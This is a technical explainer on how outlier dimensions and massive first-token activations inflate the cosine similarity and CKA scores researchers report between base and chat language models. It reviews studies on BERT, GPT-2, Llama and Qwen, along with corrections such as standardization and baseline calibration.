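# How outlier dimensions and massive activations inflate the measured similarity of base and chat models

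## Measuring how much chat training changes a model's activations

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions, because text on the web often does. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good replies, and usually also on ratings of its answers. The resulting chat model follows instructions, holds a conversation and refuses some requests. Many companies publish both models. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is a base model with eight billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is its chat version.

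Chat training adjusts the base model's parameters, so the two models have the same architecture and much else in common. Researchers often measure their internal similarity with a single score, which tends to be high, sometimes above 0.99. But a few very large activations can push the score that high on their own, however much the other activations have changed.

### Paired activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token of the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads it and adds its own output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It has d coordinates, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Here, "activation" means the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token.

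To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers feed the same text to both and record the activations at the same layer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this at layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web text and chat data. Because both models read the same text and generate none, any difference between their activation vectors at a token comes from their parameters. Over n tokens, this gives two matrices with n rows and d columns, X for the base model and Y for the chat model, where row i of each is the activation vector at token i.

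The columns correspond too, because the chat model inherits the base model's coordinates. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that separately trained models lack this correspondence, so comparing them coordinate by coordinate makes little sense.

### What depends on the answer

Interpretability researchers build tools on either the base or the chat model and would like to use them on the other. Many of these tools use a concept direction, which is a direction in activation space that tracks a concept. It is often computed as the difference between two groups' mean activations. A probe measures the concept by projecting activations onto this direction. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations, as a steering vector, to change the model's behaviour.

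Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested both uses on Llama-3.1-8B. They built a truthfulness probe by subtracting the mean activation of false statements from that of true ones. On statements about cities, the base model's probe classified the chat model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own probe. On the worst of six datasets, the base model's probe was 2.3 points less accurate than the chat model's own. The base model's direction also worked about as well as the chat model's own as a steering vector. However, the direction for refusing harmful requests mostly did not transfer from base to chat, so no single score for the pair of models could have predicted both results.

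The similarity of base and chat activations matters more for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because training one takes a lot of compute. An SAE is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used 800 million tokens to train an SAE from scratch and 5 million to adapt an existing base-model SAE to the chat model. Researchers already commonly reuse base-model SAEs on chat models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relies on an SAE with about two million features, which the researchers trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and then applied to chat conversations in later versions. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that base-model SAEs, applied to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, harmed next-token prediction only slightly more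 than SAEs trained on the chat model itself.

### Cosine similarity and CKA

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so if chat training doubled every activation, every cosine would still be 1. Minder and colleagues did observe larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base model.

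Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole matrices. The linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used by default because a more elaborate version gave similar results in most of their experiments, first subtracts from each column of X and Y its mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. There is an easier way to picture it. For each model, write down an n-by-n table with the dot product of every pair of centred rows. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each unrolled into one long vector. It therefore scores how well the models agree on which inputs resemble each other, from 0 to 1.

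Rotating either model's activation space doesn't change CKA, because rotation preserves dot products. CKA also ignores overall scale, and its centring step removes any constant vector added to every row. If chat training only rotated the space so that each activation ended up at right angles to its old position, CKA would be exactly 1, but the cosine between each activation and its old position would be 0, and a probe from the base model would read the wrong direction in the chat model. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) takes a CKA of 1 to mean that fine-tuning left a layer's representation unchanged, but it shows only that the two representations match up to rotation, scale and a constant shift.

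CKA is sensitive to the relative size of different directions, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including stretching a single direction, gives the same score to any two full-rank representations when there are at least as many dimensions as inputs. They also found that networks trained from different random starts agree on their largest directions of variation, which suggested that size carries information. This is a good argument when the task is to match layers across separately trained networks. But when CKA compares a base model with its chat version, the directions with the most variance dominate the score, and chat training may have mainly changed other directions.

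### What goes into the average

Papers that report "cosine similarity" can calculate it in different ways. One method takes the cosine between the base and chat vectors at each token and averages the results, so every token counts equally, regardless of the length of its vector. Another averages each model's vectors over all tokens, then takes the cosine between the two means. With this second method, changes in different directions at different tokens can cancel out, so the score can reach 1 even if every token's vector has changed. Tokens with very long vectors also have more influence on the mean.

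In CKA, each row of the activation matrices can represent a token or a whole prompt. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* uses tokens to compare models before and after fine-tuning on particular tasks, and finds the largest changes near the final layers. When a row represents a prompt, it is often the activation at the prompt's last token. Using only last tokens normally excludes the first token of each text, which CKA over tokens includes unless researchers remove it.

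Some researchers compute both cosine similarity and CKA, using one to check the other. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this when comparing neighbouring layers of a single model, because cosine similarity compares token vectors directly while CKA compares the relations among them. Agreement between the two measures is reassuring only if no common cause, such as a few huge activation values, has raised both.

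Preprocessing also matters. *REEF* (2024), a method for detecting whether one model derives from another, reports an average CKA of 0.9930 at matching layers between Llama-2-7B and models derived from it, over 200 prompts. Those models include a code model and a compressed copy of the original as well as the chat version, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of chat training. According to *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which reproduces the method, REEF's convention is to standardize the activations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After that step, no single coordinate can outweigh the rest through size alone, so a score near 1 must have another explanation.

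Very high scores also occur where behaviour has plainly changed. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and found CKA above 0.998 in all three models examined. In one model family, Granite 3.3, the same kind of training had enabled the model to solve problems it could not solve at the start. These were not base and chat pairs, but it is similarly puzzling that the score stays so high when ability changes.

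### Where the large numbers sit

Activation vectors tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it by averaging the cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different contexts. This average, the usual measure of anisotropy, is 0 when the vectors spread evenly over all directions and approaches 1 when they all lie in a narrow cone.

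One source of anisotropy is an outlier dimension, or rogue dimension, which is a coordinate of the residual stream whose mean or variance is far larger than the others' across most tokens. Researchers have measured such coordinates in BERT, GPT-2 and other early models. A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few fixed coordinates at only a few tokens, usually the first, so it affects far fewer rows of the matrix than an outlier dimension does.

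In many models the first token is the BOS token, a special marker placed at the beginning of a text. It often acts as an attention sink. Attention is the mechanism by which a token draws information from earlier tokens, and a sink receives much of the attention regardless of the sink token's content. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, Kissane and colleagues found that fewer than one token in 2,000 had an abnormally long activation vector, and that all of these were BOS tokens.

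### A large component that both models share

A small calculation shows how size alone produces a high cosine. Let the base model's vector at some token be c + a and the chat model's be c + b. The component c, of length m, is common to both. The remainders a and b each have length s, stand at right angles to c, and have cosine r with each other. The dot product of the two vectors is m² + r s², and each vector has squared length m² + s², so

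total cosine = (m² + r s²) / (m² + s²)

If m = 50 and s = 10, the total similarity is 2500/2600, or 0.96, when the remainders are unrelated (r = 0). It is 1 when they are identical and 0.92 when they point in exactly opposite directions, so every possible change to the remainders falls within a range of 0.08. A reported 0.99 corresponds to r = 0.74 and a reported 0.98 to r = 0.48, so a difference of 0.01, which most readers would ignore, separates fairly similar remainders from rather dissimilar ones.

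The shared component c can lie in a single coordinate. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, for example, that coordinate could have the value 50 while the other 4,095 have values of about 0.16 each. Any changes chat training made to those 4,095 values would then barely affect the measured similarity.

If c is the same at every token, subtracting each model's mean vector removes it, and the cosine of what remains is r (provided the remainders average to zero). *IsoScore* (2021) notes that the average cosine of random pairs depends heavily on the mean of the data and drops to about zero after centring, however unevenly the points are spread. CKA centres by definition, so a constant component cannot inflate it, but a large component that varies from token to token can, and so can a single token with enormous activations. Centring is not enough in those cases. The alternatives are to standardize,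 to drop the coordinates or tokens responsible, or to compare the models only along a chosen set of directions (a subspace-restricted comparison).

### Reading a score against a floor

In the example, remainders with nothing in common give a score of 0.96. This is the floor, the value a measure gives to unrelated inputs or unrelated structure, and a high score means little without knowing how far it is above the floor. Ethayarajh gives the hypothetical case of a word whose vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than random words are, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context barely affects them. He therefore subtracts the random average from the raw score. Dividing the result by the distance from the floor to 1 makes the maximum score 1 again, and in the shared-component example this gives exactly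 r.

CKA also has a floor, which depends on the sample. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline". To estimate one, they hold X fixed, shuffle the rows of Y to pair them with X's at random, and recompute the score many times. Their calibrated score is 0 when the original score is below a threshold calculated from the shuffled scores, and its maximum is still 1. They also show that CKA's floor rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs.

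CKA can be close to 1 even for unrelated matrices if they have far more columns than rows. Tang and colleagues computed it between two matrices of independent random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, and got 0.976. Suppose the matrices X and Y have n rows and d columns, and their entries have mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the d² entries of YᵀX then has an expected square of n, so the numerator of CKA is about n d². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries are each about n and the others behave like those of YᵀX, so its squared norm is about d n² + n d², and the same holds for YᵀY. The ratio is therefore about d/(n + d), which is 0.976 for these matrices and would be 0.95 at 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-2-7B. The baseline for REEF's 0.9930 was lower than that, because real activations concentrate in far fewer directions than random noise, and REEF's unrelated models scored low.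 Still, 200 prompts are few for 4,096-dimensional vectors. A debiased version of CKA, which leaves out each input's dot product with itself, gave 0.001 for the random matrices.

Debiasing does not settle what two unrelated language models should score. Tang and colleagues took seven base models and their chat versions and compared last-token activations at layer 18, again over 200 prompts:

| Pairs compared | Average CKA | Average debiased CKA |
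|---|---|---|
| Base model and its own chat version | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Models from different families | 0.718 | 0.646 |

The second row is a different kind of baseline, since all these models learned from similar text and came to organize it in similar ways. The score of 0.801 looks much less impressive against this baseline than against zero. In one case, the base version of Qwen3-1.7b even scored higher with the base version of Qwen2.5-7b (0.685) than with its own chat version (0.674).

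A floor computed by shuffling rows can fail to reveal that massive activations are inflating CKA. If one token's activation is enormous in both models, its row dominates both matrices and CKA is near 1. Shuffling the rows of Y nearly always pairs the enormous row with a different token's row, so the shuffled scores fall and the real score seems far above chance. A shuffle that kept first tokens paired with first tokens and mixed only the others would also give a floor near 1.

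## Outlier dimensions and cosine similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five coordinates often dominate the cosine similarity between tokens in a language model, and named these coordinates rogue dimensions. They tested four base models, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates per token vector. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in masked words, GPT-2 to predict the next token, and XLNet to predict tokens in a shuffled order.

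The study compares tokens only within the same model, so it gives no direct evidence about base and chat models. But the arithmetic is the same when the two vectors come from different models.

### Splitting the score by dimension

Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Term i is the contribution of coordinate i. Averaged over many random pairs of tokens, the terms add up to the anisotropy, so a coordinate's share is its average term divided by the anisotropy. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.13%.

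Timkey and van Schijndel took 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 128, and sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.981, and one coordinate accounted for 99.6% of it. In GPT-2's final layer, the average was 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, had an average of 0.130, and its largest coordinate accounted for 3.1% of it.

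The dominant coordinates have means far from zero. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Without the large coordinate, a token's vector has a length of about 21.3. Putting m = 180 and s = 21.3 into the shared-component formula gives a cosine of 0.986 for two tokens that have nothing else in common. The measured average cosine is lower, 0.884, probably because the large coordinate is much smaller at some tokens than at others.

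After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity, the average cosine between random pairs of token representations was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. A few dimensions therefore caused most of the narrow cone that Ethayarajh had found in BERT and GPT-2.

### Constant outliers and varying outliers

An outlier dimension can raise the average score without changing which pairs score highest. In the earlier example, with a shared component of length 50 and remainders of length 10, all scores fell between 0.92 and 1. If that shared component is a single coordinate with the value 50 at every token, ranking pairs by score gives the same order as ranking them by r, the cosine of their remainders.

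If the coordinate is instead +50 at half of the tokens and −50 at the other half, two tokens with the same sign have a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 1, and two with opposite signs have one between −1 and −0.92. The sign of this one coordinate almost entirely determines which pairs look similar, even though random pairs average about 0 and the space therefore seems to have no anisotropy.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured this second effect by computing the cosine of every pair with and without the top coordinates and correlating the two sets of scores. The squared correlation, r² (a different r from the one above), is the proportion of variance in the full cosine that the remaining coordinates explain.

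| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of the largest coordinate | r² after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 |

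In GPT-2's final layer, the largest coordinate contributed three quarters of the average cosine similarity between tokens. But it added roughly the same amount to most pairs, and similarity computed from the other 767 coordinates still explained 82% of the variance in the full scores. In layer 11 of BERT, the other 767 coordinates explained under 5%, so the token pairs that look similar with all 768 coordinates are almost unrelated to the pairs that look similar without the largest one.

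Removing one coordinate can understate the problem when several are large. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied about 27% each. Removing one left r² at 0.967, but removing all three left 0.352. (The published figures for removing five dimensions are identical to those for three in every transformer layer, which looks like a slip.)

These coordinates often take distinctive values for full stops and for tokens at the very start of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between the first tokens of two sequences is above 0.99, compared with 0.623 and 0.564 for tokens elsewhere.

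Timkey and van Schijndel did not consider base and chat models, but the difference between constant and varying outliers also matters when comparing them. Suppose both models have the coordinate that switches between +50 and −50, with the same sign at the same token. The cosine between the base and chat vectors is then at least 0.92 at every token, however chat training changed the other coordinates. The average cosine between random pairs is still 0, so it doesn't reveal the inflation. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove the inflation, because the coordinate's mean is already 0.

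The four models are small and old, but newer ones also have outlier dimensions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every transformer it examined has a handful of dimensions with magnitudes ten to a hundred times the median. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) found that a single coordinate accounts for 41% of the variance of sentence vectors in GPT-2, 15% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 3% in Mistral-7B. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar figures for individual tokens, with an average of 9% and a range of 1% to 17% across models.

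Those percentages are too small to explain a cosine of 0.99 on their own. If two models matched exactly on a coordinate with 9% of the variance and on nothing else, the cosine of their centred activations would average roughly 0.09. A cosine near 1 on raw activations needs another source, such as a large mean, a few tokens with enormous activations, or real similarity in the other coordinates.

### Four corrections

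Timkey and van Schijndel tested four ways to reduce the influence of outlier dimensions against human ratings of how similar or related two words are. The ratings came from four datasets with 4,577 distinct word pairs in total. Because people rated the words without context, Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then measured how well the similarity of the resulting vectors tracked the ratings.

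The simplest correction is mean subtraction, which removes a constant outlier but not a varying one. It substantially improved the match with human ratings in most cases. It failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions have exceptionally high variance, so one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked similar.

Standardization, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, worked best of the four. It improved on the raw activations in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT.

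A third method, all-but-the-top, comes from Mu and Viswanath's earlier work on word vectors. It subtracts the mean and then deletes the top few principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. They suggested deleting one component per hundred dimensions, so Timkey and van Schijndel deleted seven. This generally improved the match with human ratings, but in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 the match remained about as poor as before. Deleting only one component gave a better result in RoBERTa. In GPT-2's final layer, no number of deleted components made a significant difference.

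Ranking replaces the values in each vector with their ranks, from 1 for the smallest to 768 for the largest, and correlates the ranks of the two vectors. If the two largest values are 180 and 2, they become 768 and 767. A large outlier still tends to have the highest or lowest rank in every vector, but it is only one of 768 ranks and has little effect on the correlation. Ranking needs no statistics from a corpus, and it improved the match in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization or all-but-the-top.

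With these corrections, cosine similarities from the late layers matched human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better. Earlier researchers had concluded from raw cosines that late layers lose much of the meaning of words. The late layers did contain this information, but a few coordinates obscured it in the raw cosines.

Parupudi tested ranking and the removal of top principal components on a wider range of 19 encoders, using seven datasets of sentence pairs. Ranking's correlation with the human labels was 0.053 higher than cosine's on the nine encoders with concentrated variance, and no different on the other ten. Deleting ten principal components raised cosine's average correlation on the first group from 0.324 to 0.417. Deleting ten random directions barely narrowed ranking's advantage, so the improvement came from removing the principal components specifically.

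Deleting the top components lowered the correlation by 0.014 on the ten encoders with well-spread variance, because those components carried useful information. Parupudi also found that cosine improved on GPT-2, where all-but-the-top had failed for Timkey and van Schijndel. The two tests differ in several ways, including that one uses sentence vectors and the other uses word vectors from the final layer, so neither result establishes how well the method works on GPT-2 in general.

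All these tests measure how well similarity within a model matches human ratings of meaning. A correction that does well on them may not be the best one for finding what chat training changed, since changes in style or in how often the model refuses requests may have little to do with word meaning.

### Why outliers occupy single coordinates

Standardization and ranking treat each coordinate separately, so they correct for outliers only when the outliers are confined to single coordinates. Rotating the whole space spreads a large coordinate across all the others but leaves every cosine unchanged. After the rotation, no coordinate has an unusual standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer reduces the outlier's effect on cosine similarity.

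It isn't obvious why outliers line up with coordinates. Because each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through learned matrices, one could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a model that computes the same function. A feature with an arbitrary direction would put only about 1/√d of its size into each coordinate, or about 3% in a stream of 1,280 dimensions.

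A model has a privileged basis when particular coordinates of its activations have special properties. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of the AI company Anthropic looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. The activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

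They first suspected normalization, which rescales a vector before a layer uses it, because the standard version treats coordinates separately. Replacing it with a version that works the same way however the space is rotated did not remove the outliers. They then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and it learned as well as the original. Kurtosis in the residual stream was about 3, but the outliers reappeared after the rotation into the layers' own coordinates.

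This made limited numerical precision an unlikely cause and left the Adam optimizer as the main candidate, though Elhage and colleagues blamed it only provisionally. Adam scales each parameter's update by a running record of that parameter's own gradients, so it treats the coordinates in which the parameters are stored differently from other directions.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained small GPT-2 models with different optimizers to test whether the optimizer causes the outliers. Kurtosis, which is higher when outliers are more extreme, was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related RMSProp and about 3 with plain gradient descent, which learned more slowly and produced a worse model. They then built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients first, which removed the outliers without making the model worse.

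The optimizer may not be the only cause of outliers. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with the Muon optimizer for most of the model, but to remove the outliers they also had to give normalization a single scale for all coordinates and add a learned matrix next to the embeddings. With all three changes, a model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model. In shorter runs on 100 billion tokens, the two kinds of model scored nearly the same on benchmarks, 41.4 and 41.5. The model without outliers still had attention sinks.

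The model with the rotated residual stream has no outlier coordinates because the large magnitude is spread over many coordinates. It can still dominate cosine similarity just as outlier coordinates do, and standardization would not remove it. A method that identifies directions, such as all-but-the-top, could still find it.

### Whether outlier dimensions affect behaviour

A model can learn without outlier dimensions, but one that has developed them may still depend on them. To find out, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and recorded how the model's predictions changed. They measured the change with the KL divergence between the original probabilities P and the new probabilities Q:

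D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and the result, averaged over 10,000 predictions, is 0 when the predictions are unchanged. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Removing an outlier dimension often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary one, but far less than its share of the cosine similarity would suggest.

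A huge coordinate in the final activation can have little effect on a model's predictions. The model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, which is the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token. If the token vectors have tiny entries in the outlier coordinate, that coordinate changes the logits very little. If the entries are nearly equal for all tokens, it adds nearly the same number to every logit, which barely changes the probabilities.

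Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *BERT Busters*. Disabling two outlier dimensions in every layer of BERT at once raised its prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, disabling two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, and the model filled gaps in ordinary sentences with nonsense. Disabling outlier dimensions also affected XLNet and GPT-2, although disabling one dimension in the large version of GPT-2 raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2.

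However, Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling the two dimensions in BERT's last layer alone did not disrupt the model, and that the damage grew as they disabled them in earlier layers too. A change in an early layer passes through every later layer, and those layers were trained with the outlier present. Fine-tuning could largely make up for the loss. When they disabled the dimensions before fine-tuning BERT on language tasks, scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 8.6 to 44.1 points when they disabled them afterwards.

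In more recent models, however, the last layer does have outlier dimensions that matter. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025). They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 text fragments fell within the top 1% of all activation values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in its last layer, and most of these were not outliers in earlier layers.

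| Study and model | Outlier dimensions disabled | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timkey and van Schijndel, GPT-2 and XLNet | One at a time | Final layer | Almost no change in predictions |
| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT | 2 | Last 2 layers | Loss rises from 2.30 to 2.67 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT | 2 | All 12 layers | Loss rises from 2.30 to 4.53 |
| Macocco and colleagues, Qwen 14B | 38 | Last layer | Accuracy falls from 49.9% to 32.2% |
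| Macocco and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 12 | Last layer | Accuracy falls from 49.2% to 41.8% |
| Macocco and colleagues, Gemma 9B | 6 | Last layer | Accuracy falls from 48.4% to 48.0% |

In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions favoured frequent tokens such as "the" and "in". With all last-layer dimensions except the outliers set to zero, Pythia 12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments. With only the outliers disabled, it predicted 11,116 distinct tokens instead of the usual 7,504.

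Macocco and colleagues split each logit into the part from outlier dimensions and the part from the rest. The outliers raised the logits of frequent tokens by default, even where a rare word was the right continuation, and the other dimensions corrected for this. When Pythia predicted "States", for example, the outliers strongly raised the logit of "the", but the other dimensions outweighed them.

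The other three models didn't fit this pattern. In Gemma 9B and OPT 13B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancelled out, and disabling them reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In StableLM 12B, disabling them greatly impaired the model, but the dimensions favoured no identifiable set of tokens. Macocco and colleagues also note that earlier work on BERT found the reverse of their own result, with the model predicting frequent tokens more often after outliers were removed.

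These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies removed different things. Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from one late layer, Kovaleva and colleagues removed the same coordinates from every layer, and Macocco and colleagues removed up to 38 coordinates from the last layer of much larger models. In most of these larger models, outlier dimensions do contribute something, but they could still dominate cosine similarity far more than behaviour. Qwen 14B's accuracy was 32.2% without its 38 outlier dimensions and 1.3% with only those dimensions. Macocco and colleagues did not measure cosine similarity, so no single study shows the effects on both similarity and behaviour in a modern model.

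*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use outliers for rescaling, which may explain the outliers in earlier layers. Normalization divides a vector by its overall size, so one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. When a 24-billion-parameter model was given a separate gate for rescaling, its activations stayed small throughout training. If this explanation is right, an outlier can matter because it rescales the other coordinates, even when its own value carries little information.

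Fine-tuning can also put information into an outlier dimension. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five two-way classification tasks, then classified new examples by checking whether the single coordinate with the highest variance was above or below a threshold. For GPT-2, this gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the full model. Accuracy fell further for BERT, from 83.6% to 69.4%, and for RoBERTa, from 88.2% to 71.2%. The experiment shows that GPT-2's highest-variance coordinate contains the answer, but not that the model needs that coordinate, because Rudman and colleagues never removed it.

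The same three coordinates had the highest variance in GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning, and the average variance of the largest rose from 619 to 3,512. If chat training works similarly, a base model and its chat version share outlier coordinates, which can inflate the cosine similarity between their activations. Some of the change from chat training may also lie in those coordinates. Deleting them would reveal changes elsewhere but hide any change within them. Standardizing activations with the base model's mean and standard deviation would keep that change visible.

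## Massive activations at the first token of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models

Unlike outlier dimensions, massive activations occur at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a value massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output.

### Location and size

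For a short sentence, each layer of Llama-2-7B outputs about 40,000 values, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found at most four massive ones among them. These were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Other models have different coordinates and sometimes more tokens:

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
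| Llama-2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token only | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

The sentences had no BOS token, so the first token was an ordinary word or part of one. Adding a BOS token did not change the affected positions or coordinates in the two Llama models. In Mixtral, some of the massive activations moved to the BOS token.

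In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and fade in the last two layers. In Llama-2-13B, they appear at layer 4. A comparison of middle layers therefore includes them unless researchers exclude the tokens where they occur.

Removing outlier dimensions doesn't necessarily remove massive activations. Using a standard definition based on how often a coordinate exceeds 6, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of which held a massive activation.

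Massive activations can strongly affect cosine similarity at the first token of Llama-2-13B. The two massive values, 1,264 and 781, have a combined length of 1,486. If each of the other 5,118 coordinates had a magnitude of 1, more than twice the median, their combined length would be only about 72. If a chat model had the same two massive values, the shared-component formula would give a cosine of 0.998 when the other coordinates are unrelated and 0.995 when they point in exactly opposite directions.

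### A constant the model needs

Massive activations vary little with the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest value in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. To test whether the model needs them, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing the values with their averages left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero had no such effect.

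Models seem to develop massive activations because of how attention works. From layer 3 of Llama-2-7B onwards, most attention goes to the two tokens with massive activations, so both are attention sinks. Their contribution to the other tokens is nearly the same at every position and for every text, so it acts like a constant added to the output of attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with such a constant built in, as an extra learned key and value in each attention head. It developed no massive activations and performed as well as the standard version.

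### From a feed-forward block to an attention sink

Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through both blocks in Llama and Qwen models.

The first token attends only to itself, because a token cannot attend to later tokens. Early attention blocks therefore apply the same linear map to it whatever text follows, and this map turns its vector towards a particular direction, s. This happens with almost any token. In the seven models tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had probably changed little during training. Full stops and line breaks can produce massive activations in a similar way because they attend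 mostly to themselves in early layers.

An early feed-forward block then produces the massive values. In these models the block computes

FFN(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where h is the token's normalized vector, the W's are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. In Llama-2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU barely altered its input at the affected tokens. If it is ignored, each output coordinate is a sum of products of two linear functions of h. In the coordinates with massive activations, a single direction dominates that sum:

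output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Doubling the component of h along s quadruples the output. The direction s is almost the same for all affected coordinates, so they become large together, in nearly fixed proportions set by the constants λₖ. Most tokens have almost no component along s, so they get no massive values.

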